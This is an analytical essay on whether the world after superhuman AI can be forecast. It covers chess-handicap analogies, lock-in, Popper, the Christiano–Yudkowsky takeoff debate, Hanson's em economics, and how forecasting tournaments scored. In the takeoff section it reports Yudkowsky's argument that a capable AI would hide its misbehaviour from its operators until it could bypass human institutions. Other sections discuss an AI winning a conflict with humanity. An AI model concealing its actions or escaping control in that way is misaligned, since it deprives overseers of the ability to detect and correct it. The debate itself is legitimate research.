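Another argument relies on what Yudkowsky called an "antiprediction" in *Disjunctions, antipredictions, etc* (2008). His example is a man who said his chances in a lottery were "fifty-fifty", because either he would win or he wouldn't. A forecast that he will lose may sound bold to him, but it only spreads the odds evenly over the possible tickets. Someone could similarly argue that only a tiny share of possible goals involve keeping people alive and well, so a superintelligence would by default have other goals. But a lottery draws its numbers at random, whereas AI companies train their systems to behave in ways people like. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether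 that training will still shape what an AI does once it is much more capable than its trainers, and counting possible goals doesn't settle that.

### How large a gap is decisive

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, A's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A player rated 1100 who faces a program rated about 3550 has an expected score of less than one in a million. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, rated roughly 1100, played Stockfish with some of its pieces removed to test how large a head start would make up for a gap like that.

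| Pieces Stockfish gave up | titotal's win rate | Rating needed to do as well in an even game |
|---|---|---|
| Rook | about 2% | about 2750 |
| Two bishops | about 50% | about 3549 |
| Queen | about 90% | about 3900 |

When Stockfish started without a knight, titotal lost badly every time. A stronger player needs less help, and titotal found that a grandmaster had won 80% of games against Komodo, another program, when it started without a knight. The samples were small, and Stockfish's developers had not trained it on such positions, so a program built for handicap games would probably do better. Still, an amateur beat a superhuman player most of the time by starting with an extra queen, so a result that looked certain in an even game depended on the starting position.

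A superhuman player can also have weaknesses that rarely help its opponents. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything. People quickly see that the game is a draw, while Stockfish rates it as clearly winning for White. Stockfish would still beat nearly everyone, because such positions rarely come up. An AI's foolish mistakes are therefore weak evidence that people could defeat it.

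In a conflict with a superintelligence, people would start out controlling the factories, the armies and the power switches. Nobody knows whether that advantage is comparable to an extra knight or an extra queen in chess. In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's experiment, one reader argued that life is so much more complicated than chess that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replied that the real world is chaotic, so intelligence may help only on average and over a long time. A genius can't forecast next year's weather much better than an ordinary meteorologist. The value of extra intelligence probably varies a lot by activity, from high for breaking into computers to low for long-range weather forecasting.

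The size of the head start also depends on the path. It will be smaller if companies have already handed their factories and networks over to AI systems, and larger if governments have kept some of them separate. Someone forecasting the outcome has to forecast these choices too, unless the gap in ability is so large that no head start could matter. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that AI will keep improving until the gap is that large. This may be right, but it assumes that people keep building better systems.

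Their prediction is conditional, as the "If" in their book's title indicates, and they wrote the book partly to persuade governments to stop anyone from building a superintelligence. They avoid predicting whether governments will do so, because that depends on politics over the next few years, which is hard to forecast. They can therefore be nearly certain about what would follow from building superintelligence and still be quite unsure whether humanity will survive the century.

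### Who wins, and what winning means

Critics of the argument ask what would count as winning for an AI. A chess game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and everyone agrees on which has happened. Chess is also zero-sum, meaning that one side gains exactly what the other loses, but people and AI systems may have interests in common. It also isn't obvious that all the people would be on one side and all the AI systems on the other. "Winning" might mean that an AI gets more resources than people have, or that it kills everyone. An AI could get nearly everything it wanted and leave the people on Earth alone because removing them wasn't worth the trouble.

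*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, in the magazine Understanding AI, divides the book's argument into three steps: AI with superhuman intelligence is on its way, it will gain a great deal of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power well. The chess argument mainly supports the second step, so better evidence about chess would hardly change the probabilities of the other two. Someone who gave each step a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all three at 73%. At 70% each, it would be 34%.

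Some coarse questions can be answered even across a huge gap in intelligence. In the mailing-list debate with Vinge, the computer scientist Hal Finney argued that people might predict some simple features of superhuman behaviour, even if, as is often said, they could no more understand a superhuman mind than insects can understand humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, including people, and so gets right what matters most to it about them. Lice and cockroaches do well around humans without understanding them at all. The comparison also suggests how such predictions could fail, since nothing in a cockroach's experience of humans would prepare it for a new insecticide.

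Yudkowsky recognised this limit in *Cognitive uncontainability* (2015), where he calls an agent uncontainable if another mind can't hold all of its possible strategies. A strong chess program is uncontainable for a beginner within the game, but not in the wider world, because the beginner knows that it won't reach out and upset the board. A superintelligence acting in the real world wouldn't be confined to a game. Yudkowsky and Soares think this makes its victory more certain, because it would have options that its opponents hadn't considered. But it also makes it harder to list the forms that victory might take.

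### Physical limits and competition

Some forecasts of the aftermath need no knowledge of anyone's goals. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a superintelligence will have to obey the same physics as everyone else. It will need energy from the sun, the Earth or the moon, and networks to carry the energy to where it is useful. If it builds an engine that runs on heat, the fraction of the heat it can turn into work is at most

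$$1 - \frac{T_{\text{cold}}}{T_{\text{hot}}}$$

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine running between 1,500 and 300 kelvin can't do better than 80%, whoever designs it.

The post also uses chess to argue that superhuman inventions may look familiar. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself, rediscovered openings that people had used for centuries. It was also beatable, losing 24 of 1,200 games against the chess engine Stockfish. Readers replied that AI play looks less familiar in Go, which has many more possible strategies. If AI play becomes stranger as games allow more strategies, chess may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do in the real world.

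Long-range forecasts seem safest when they are based on physics, but physics leaves open most of what people care about. For example, the limit on the efficiency of heat engines will hold whether or not any people are alive, so we can't use it to predict whether people will survive.

Competition might narrow the possibilities further. Bostrom thought that if many independent agents competed after the Singularity, economics could be used to predict some of their behaviour. They would presumably avoid waste, for instance, and trade when both sides gained, because agents that didn't would be outcompeted by those that did. This could apply even to minds whose thoughts no human could follow. But Bostrom suspected that there might not be many competing agents, because a single one might take control. Economics would then be little help in predicting what that agent did with its power.

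### Lock-in

A single dominant power would be predictable for a different reason if it never changed. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AGI would let institutions keep the same values for an extraordinarily long time. One of several definitions of lock-in, quoted in *What is lock-in?*, counts a property of the world as locked in if it will very probably last for a very long time. Under that definition, anything locked in is predictable, at least to people who know what has been locked in.

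Past institutions have changed for reasons that AI could remove. Finnveden and colleagues list foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, and technological or social changes that favoured new values. AI systems don't die of old age, and they could go on interpreting an institution's goals as its founders would have. A digital copy of those goals can last indefinitely if machines keep checking it for errors. If the institution were also stronger than all its rivals combined, nobody could overthrow it. Finnveden and colleagues claim in their summary that such institutions could competently pursue almost any values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

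That would require stability that no society has come close to. A society with a 1% chance of losing its core institutions each century has about even odds of keeping them for 6,900 years. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need to cut the risk to about one in 95,000 per century.

One objection is that AI systems may not store their values separately from everything else they know. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which experience can change. If AI systems are similar, their values might drift as they learn. An institution could compare its AI systems with older copies and restore those copies when it found a difference, but it might then have trouble adapting to new conditions.

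Finnveden and colleagues argue mainly that lock-in is feasible, which is a weaker claim than that it will happen. Karnofsky's forecast of a galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years depends on lock-in. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he calls this a weak point of his argument. He describes his main discussion of lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy", and Hanson has criticised him on the same point.

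Even if lock-in were guaranteed, no one today could tell what the future holds. The summary of *AGI and Lock-in* says that the long-term future is currently unpredictable and undetermined. Lock-in would move most of the uncertainty to the period when people or AI systems settle on the values. After that, someone could forecast the next million years, but anyone forecasting earlier would still have to guess who would prevail. Lock-in also fits badly with the argument from competition, so forecasters can use either argument but can't simply combine them. A power that can keep its values for a million years has to be able to stop competitors from forcing it to change.

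### When endpoints are easier to predict

Critics object that forecasts normally get worse further into the future, so anyone who says that the endpoint is easier to predict than the steps before it needs a special reason. They accept that such cases exist but say Yudkowsky hasn't shown that AI is one of them.

The common example of climate forecasting doesn't quite show that an outcome is easier to predict than the path to it. Scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 and not the weather two months from now, but climate is an average and weather is a particular event. The fair comparison is between the climate of 2040 and the climate of 2100, and it isn't obvious that 2100 is easier to predict.

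Radioactive decay is a better example. If an atom has a half-life of one minute, the best forecast of whether it will have decayed after a minute is 50%, with an expected Brier score of 0.25. After ten minutes, the chance that it is still intact is only 1 in 1,024, and the expected score falls to about 0.001. The later state is much easier to predict because decay is irreversible and bound to happen eventually. Chemical reactions can be similar. Their intermediate stages can be so short-lived that they are hard even to observe, while chemists can calculate the stable end state.

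An outcome is easy to predict only when nearly all the probability is on one answer, as it would be if the outcome were "bound to happen". Karnofsky's forecast of when AI could automate science is less certain, with roughly a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. If these probabilities are well calibrated, the expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.22, with lower scores meaning easier questions. The question about 2100 is barely easier than the one about 2060, and both are harder than the one about 2036, because he leaves a one in three chance that it won't happen this century.

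For chemical reactions, theory and many experiments show where a reaction will end up. The critics want a comparable argument for AI that identifies a particular end state and shows that it depends little on how people develop the technology. Instrumental convergence gives a reason to expect AI systems to gather resources, but it doesn't settle what happens to people. Lock-in gives a reason to expect a stable outcome but doesn't indicate which one. Supporters can fairly answer that some endpoints were foreseeable from simple facts. Leonardo da Vinci could infer from birds that flying machines were possible, though his designs looked nothing like a modern aircraft. Human brains similarly show that intelligence is possible, and it would be odd if they were the best minds that physics allows. The critics mostly accept this, but they think a high probability of extinction this century is a much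 stronger claim than "superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous".

Another objection is that anyone who can predict an endpoint should also be able to predict at least some of the steps towards it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month. Someone who expects Stockfish to win should also expect it to be ahead by the thirtieth move. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the outcome, their theory should imply some prediction that other people could check before superintelligence arrives.

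Defenders reply that a correct theory might predict few useful warnings. It could imply that companies will first build fairly safe and helpful AI systems that do a lot of office work, and dangerous ones later. People who expect everything to turn out well also predict the safe systems, so seeing them arrive wouldn't favour either side.

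## The views that see no difference between before and after

Vinge, like Yudkowsky and Soares, treated the arrival of superhuman AI as a dividing line for forecasters, though he disagreed with them about whether the period before or after it is easier to predict. Others think forecasters face much the same problems in both periods. The pessimists among them think new knowledge upsets forecasts in every period. The optimists think extending trends, applying economics and studying past technologies will work about as well after transformative AI as before it.

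### Popper's argument

The pessimists' best-known argument comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. His targets were Marx and other thinkers who claimed to have found the laws of history, an approach he called historicism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the version in Popper's preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, which goes roughly like this:

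1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So a theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics is impossible.
5. So historicism fails, because it needs such a theory.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Popper's short defence of that step was that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". McDonough's example is Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because population was growing faster than the food supply. Malthus could not allow for what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

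Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results, a conclusion that *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes. A machine could find out what it will discover next only by discovering it. Popper extended this to whole societies, which would mean that a society of superintelligent machines couldn't foresee its own discoveries either, even if it could easily have foreseen ours.

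Vinge's wall depended on superhuman minds inventing things that people could not. Popper's argument applies equally to human inventions, including those that lead up to transformative AI. Researchers published the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Anyone who could have described it fully in 2010 would have invented it seven years early. If Popper is right, forecasters have never been able to see more than a short way ahead.

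McDonough adds that a forecast can defeat itself when people learn of it. Marx told capitalists which weaknesses might bring about a revolution, and they could then change how they ran their businesses. A convincing forecast of an AI disaster, whether before or after transformative AI arrives, might likewise lead governments to prevent it.

Forecasters can often predict how fast a technology will improve without knowing how engineers will improve it. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec extended the trend in computing power and concluded that computers would reach the speed he estimated for the human brain by about 2010. They did, but the human-level AI he also expected by then didn't arrive, because it needed other discoveries that couldn't be predicted from the trend in computing power.

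Popper's defenders can say they would expect this. Jordan (1963), in *Philosophy and Ideology*, explains that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and that forecasters can never be sure they know all of those conditions. The longer the forecast, the more likely one of them is to change. This is a good reason to distrust long extrapolations, but it does not show that they contain no information.

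Popper himself accepted predictions that certain developments will follow if certain conditions are met, and economists often make predictions of this kind. Someone could agree with his whole argument and still predict that if AI can do most office work for a tenth of the usual wage, employers will hire fewer office workers.

His argument also doesn't quite make the two periods equally predictable. If AI speeds up discovery, forecasts of what comes after would fail for the same reason as forecasts of the approach, but sooner.

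### The missing fire alarm

In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued more specifically that people can rarely predict with confidence when a major technology will arrive until it is a year or two away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later they flew. Enrico Fermi was similarly pessimistic about a nuclear chain reaction three years before he produced one.

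Yudkowsky's explanation is that experts judge how far away something is by whether they can see how to do it. An engineer who can't see how feels much the same whether the solution is two years away or fifty. Most people also know less than the leading team, so it looks even further away to them. The tools also keep improving. Yudkowsky guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole research community could do with neural networks five years earlier.

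Yudkowsky once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, suggesting a robot putting away dishes without breaking them and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to. He thought that people who found the two-year question so hard had no basis for confidence about the next several decades.

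He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. The researchers collectively gave even odds that within 121 years machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. A randomly chosen group answered a nearly identical question about every task, and they said 44 years. The 77-year gap between the two wordings suggests that the respondents had no stable estimate to report. This is better evidence than the story about the Wright brothers, because anyone can find a famous wrong forecast in hindsight, and Yudkowsky accepts that people who said "fifty years" were sometimes right.

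The essay's title refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thinks fire alarms work mainly by letting everyone know they can leave without looking foolish. He predicted that nothing short of AGI itself would do the same for AI, because people would always be able to argue about what a sign meant.

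Grace (2021), who works at the research group AI Impacts, replied that even fires don't usually have alarms of this kind. In a filmed rerun of the experiment, an alarm also rang, and people sitting with actors still stayed in the room. She thinks groups more often respond to danger in small steps, as one person mentions a smell, another goes to look, and concern either grows or fades. Smaller groups had already worried about and investigated whether industrial chemicals called CFCs were destroying the ozone layer when the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong evidence for the theory in 1976. Several countries then banned the chemicals. Concern about experiments that combined DNA from different organisms also started with a few biologists and spread, although some colleagues opposed them to the end.

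Grace's examples show that people act on partial evidence, but they don't show that anyone can predict a date, and nobody needed one to ban CFCs. Her reply answers the claim that things will look much the same until AGI arrives better than it answers the claim that AGI's timing is unpredictable. Yudkowsky's defenders can also agree that alarms are rare and think their rarity is bad news, since it leaves no agreed point at which to act.

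Events since 2017 have given each of them some support. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics, shortly before AGI, pointing out that no AI could write computer science papers or hold a truly sensible conversation. AI systems now do both, and experts still disagree about how close AGI is, so he was right that the signs would stay open to dispute. But he also expected people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end. Many forecasters have instead moved their dates a long way as evidence came in, which is closer to Grace's picture. (He could reply that the end is now near.)

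Yudkowsky doesn't think the aftermath is as hard to predict as the approach. In the same essay, he grants that people can sometimes say useful things about the consequences of a big development, whenever it happens. To conclude that neither period can be forecast, someone would have to combine his doubts about the approach with Popper's doubts about prediction in general.

### Christiano's case for continuity

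Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has given the most detailed argument among the optimists that the transition will be continuous. In his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, and that this earlier AI will already have transformed the world.

Christiano's reasoning is mostly economic. A slightly worse version of a system is usually easier to build, and if many companies are competing, one of them will build and sell it before the better version exists. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. It would almost certainly have been worthwhile to spend half as much six months earlier on a weaker AI that could transform the world, because its owner would have made enormous profits in the meantime. Christiano therefore expects powerful AI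 to arrive in a world that weaker AI has already changed, and he proposed testing this by how quickly world output doubles.

If he is right, the old trends won't suddenly stop applying. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it is making progress about as fast as they are, so progress just after the handover should resemble progress just before it. A forecaster who measured the pace before the handover could extrapolate from it to what follows.

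The curve could still be steep. In one of Christiano's examples, AI makes the whole field of AI research twice as fast, then doubles its speed again six months later and again three months after that. If each doubling kept taking half as long as the last, an unlimited number of them would fit into the year after the first. Something would stop this before then, but a forecaster would have little time to work out what. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander similarly compares progress to Mount Everest, where each point is only slightly higher or lower than those beside it, but the slope is too steep to ski safely. In the model he discusses there, by the researcher Tom Davidson, AI goes from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano himself gave a fast takeoff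 about a one in three chance.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about the post in a long online exchange. Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse system nearly always comes first, but he denied that it must come much earlier or have nearly as much effect. A nuclear pile that could almost sustain a chain reaction existed only an hour before the first one that could. By his estimate, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's "technology", but they have had less than 10% of humanity's effect on the world. No one launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

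Yudkowsky also saw reasons why quite capable AI might have little visible effect. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing has good reason to behave until it can hide everything, because its operators would probably catch it misbehaving. Regulation might keep other systems off the market. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly matters if getting permission to sell it takes years. He therefore expected the economy to stay on trend until an AI was capable enough to bypass human institutions altogether.

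Christiano responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. Engineers do try to make AI useful, so if general reasoning helps, they will build it in as early as they can, even in a weak form. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had still turned a chimpanzee-like animal into one that can build nuclear reactors by adding relatively few genes, which shows that a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities at once. Both are reasoning partly from a single evolutionary lineage, and it isn't clear how much that can show about software that companies are developing on purpose.

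The data were better for the board game Go. In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Go programs had been improving by about 200 Elo points a year. He put DeepMind's AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which was sixteen years of progress in about five. After allowing for extra hardware and other complications, his best guess was that AlphaZero had arrived about ten years earlier than the trend implied, and he agreed that this was a lot more than the five years he had first suggested. He attributed the jump to money, since very few people had worked on Go programs before DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem, whereas companies were already investing heavily in AI as a whole.

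Yudkowsky said the disagreement was about whether AGI is more like an innovation or like an industry. Christiano agreed, and argued that innovations start small and become more like industries by the time they matter. The Wright brothers' aircraft, for example, had to improve a lot before it was important. If Christiano is right, sudden jumps should become rarer as more money goes into AI, which forecasters can check.

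Christiano also complained that Yudkowsky kept describing past events as victories for his view without predicting anything in advance. They had trouble finding a bet because their expectations for the approach were fairly similar. Christiano guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, might soon earn less than $10 million a year and then double its revenue annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or if programmers everywhere were using it within two.

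Doubling annually from $10 million would have produced about $320 million a year after five years. Anthropic reported in late 2025 that its coding tool alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, so Christiano's guess was much too low for the field as a whole. He also expected competition to erode Nvidia's large markup on AI chips, but its profit margins rose and by 2025 it was the world's most valuable company. These mistakes don't refute continuity, since coding tools improved through many releases that programmers could try, but they show that someone can correctly predict progress without jumps and still badly misjudge its speed.

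Yudkowsky's position is harder to score, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about his book with Soares. Late in the exchange, Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect products that suddenly earned huge sums, even though he thought a world-ending system could appear suddenly. Yudkowsky answered in 2021 that his more confident beliefs concerned what happens once AI is far beyond the human level, and that the period before then is turbulent and hard to predict. That position is coherent, but it means a forecaster can't use Yudkowsky's record on the approach to judge his forecast of the aftermath.

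### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also expect ordinary methods to keep working, but they expect much slower change than Christiano does. They call AI "normal" in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* because they think people will remain in control of it and its effects will depend on the same slow social processes that shaped the effects of earlier inventions. The term allows for large effects, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

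Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products, and the adoption and spread of those products. Different factors limit the speed of each. A better model may be available to a hospital overnight, but the hospital still has to test it, retrain staff and settle who is responsible for mistakes. It has good reason to be careful. Outside researchers who tested a widely used system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, found that it missed about two thirds of cases. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect the largest effects of AI to take decades, as the effects of factory electrification did. On this view, forecasters could keep using adoption surveys and historical comparisons throughout.

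Critics answer that people now adopt software much faster than factories adopted electric motors, and they usually point to ChatGPT's early growth. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that trying a product is very different from reorganising work around it. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

A more serious objection is that an AI company can use AI in its own research without waiting for hospitals or courts to adopt it. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen inside a few companies before AI had spread through the rest of the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that AI needs real-world experience to become good at many tasks, and that it can gain this only as fast as people are willing to let it act. That is plausible for medicine or driving, but less convincing for programming and mathematics,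 where a computer can check much of the work without real-world trials.

In late 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for the magazine Asterisk with several *AI 2027* authors. They all agreed that AI would be a normal technology until someone built a strong form of AGI, and that such an AGI would not be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. So Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that ordinary methods will keep working depends partly on their forecast that no company will build and deploy such an AGI soon.

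Yudkowsky agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that institutions are slow to adopt new technology. They think this gives people time to see what is coming and adjust, while he thinks it hides how capable AI has become until one system no longer needs anyone's permission. The two sides disagree about whether any AI could bypass human institutions in that way, and the speed of adoption before then wouldn't settle the question.

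### Hanson's economics of machine worlds

Hanson expects far greater changes than Narayanan and Kapoor, but he still thinks ordinary theory can describe them. In the 1998 debate he told Vinge that the future gets gradually harder to predict the further ahead we look, as usual, and that he saw no point beyond which prediction becomes impossible. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* is a long attempt to predict that more distant future.

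The book starts from a single assumption, that engineers learn to scan human brains and run them on computers as emulations, or "ems", before anyone builds human-level AI in another way. Hanson applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to work out what would probably follow. His conclusion about wages, for example, doesn't depend on knowing what the ems are thinking or inventing. If renting the hardware for one em costs $2 an hour and an employer can copy a skilled em as often as it likes, any job paying $10 an hour will attract more copies until competition brings the wage close to $2.

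Hanson estimates that such an economy might double in size about every month, and that the era might last only a year or two before something else replaced it. He makes few claims about what would come next. A two-year forecast would cover about 24 doublings, which would take the world economy nearly five centuries at its present pace of roughly one doubling every twenty years.

One objection is that the book's starting assumption now looks wrong. Companies have built very capable AI without scanning anyone's brain, so the book may describe a world that never exists. Hanson's defenders can reply that his argument about wages needs only cheap copying and competition, which apply to any software that can do a job. This saves only some of his conclusions. He chose ems partly because they would have human minds, which let him use what social scientists know about people, and that knowledge may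 be a poor guide to other kinds of AI.

Another objection, from Bostrom, is that economics would be little help if a single power took control. Hanson thinks such a takeover is unlikely, because innovation has usually come from many contributors who copy and trade with one another. His method needs something like Christiano's continuity, because a project that suddenly got far ahead of the others would remove the competition that economists' models assume.

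### What would separate the views

Some of these disagreements are factual. Past technologies had thresholds too, and researchers can compare the forecasts people made before and after them. If Vinge's view generalises, accuracy should fall sharply at the threshold, even among forecasts with the same lead time and level of detail. Popper would expect poor forecasts on both sides wherever new discoveries matter, and Hanson would expect economic theory to be useful on both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares need examples in which people foresaw the result of an invention but not its date.

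They also disagree about how feedback will behave. Christiano expects AI research to speed up gradually as AI does more of it. Yudkowsky expects something closer to a nuclear pile, in which the reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 others but grows without limit if it produces 1.001. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow steps elsewhere in the process to keep the feedback weak.

A threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes might still be preceded by statistical warning signs. Some physical and ecological systems recover more slowly from small disturbances when they are close to tipping into another state. If AI progress behaved the same way, forecasters could have a kind of alarm, though not one that everybody would understand. If it doesn't, they will have to rely on evidence that accumulates more slowly, as Grace describes.

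Christiano expects the wider economy to change visibly before the most powerful systems arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to change slowly, and Yudkowsky expects it to stay close to its trend until very late. Economic growth close to its trend would count against Christiano's view, but it would fit both a future where AI remains a normal technology and one where it kills everyone with little warning. To tell those two futures apart, forecasters would need evidence about what AI can do inside the companies that build it.

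## How forecasts of AI milestones have fared as the milestones drew near

If the approach to transformative AI is predictable, forecasts of milestones along the way should become more accurate as each milestone gets closer. Some improvement should come almost automatically. Let $T$ be the date of a milestone and $D$ the evidence that will arrive over the next year. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(T) = \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid D)\right] + \mathrm{Var}\left(\mathrm{E}[T \mid D]\right)$$

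The left side is the forecaster's uncertainty today. The first term on the right is the uncertainty they expect to remain after a year, and the second is how much they expect their best guess to move in that time. The more they expect their best guess to move, the more of today's uncertainty they should expect to lose.

This is true only on average. When a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow its forecasts, the AI Futures Project answered that on average it should. But uncertainty could easily grow if the milestone began to look further away, because the forecast would then spread over more years. The formula also assumes that forecasters use evidence well. Forecasters who keep making errors in the same direction probably don't use it well, since they could have corrected for the pattern.

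### Tournaments and expert panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better forecasts, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, answered 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the 38 questions that now have known outcomes. Four of them were about what AI could do, and the table shows the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

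| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% had a score of 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1. The experts did better than the superforecasters on all four questions, but both groups underestimated the pace of progress.

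The same people were far too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

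Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast was much better than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule either. Many of the 38 questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, where simple rules do well, so this result is less damning than it sounds. The trend rule's results on the AI questions alone would be more useful.

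The tournament's organisers also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and found that the correlations were all close to zero. So a good record of forecasting progress towards transformative AI doesn't yet help anyone decide whose forecasts to trust about what comes after.

An early test suggested that forecasters do no better over one year than over three. In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best benchmark scores as of June 2022. They expected about 13% on MATH, and the best score was about 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best score was about 68%. They were slightly too optimistic about a test of image recognition under deliberate interference, expecting 70% when the best system reached 67%.

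The institute has since set up a standing panel called LEAP, which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month. In spring 2026 it asked them to forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that any AI would reach by the end of the year. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was an hour and a half. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

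Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December means doubling about every seven months, roughly the pace METR found when it first measured time horizons back to 2019. The experts seem to have extended this older trend even though progress had been faster since 2024. Forecasting only eight months ahead did not prevent the error, because a single release produced most of the increase they had expected for the rest of the year.

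In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) reviewed forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own as a LEAP panel member. In August 2025 he had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he had predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025. Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's.

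Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also measured progress in percentage points, but he now thinks that when benchmark scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his later forecasts were more accurate. This is some evidence that forecasters can learn from a trend while it lasts.

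The yearly surveys show errors in both directions. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest invited people to forecast AI progress over the year, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses the answers. Participants expected a top score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best AI reached 81%. They underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about a factor of two. A survey for 2026 followed in January, with questions from the AI Futures Project about benchmark scores, revenues, public opinion and AI's effect on research. Nobody can score it fully until the year ends.

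Todd's point about percentage points may partly explain why people overestimated scores on SWE-bench and underestimated them on FrontierMath. Scores usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest or worst-written tasks remain. A straight-line forecast will be too low near the bottom of the curve and too high near the top. When people made their forecasts, FrontierMath was near the bottom and SWE-bench was already above 70%.

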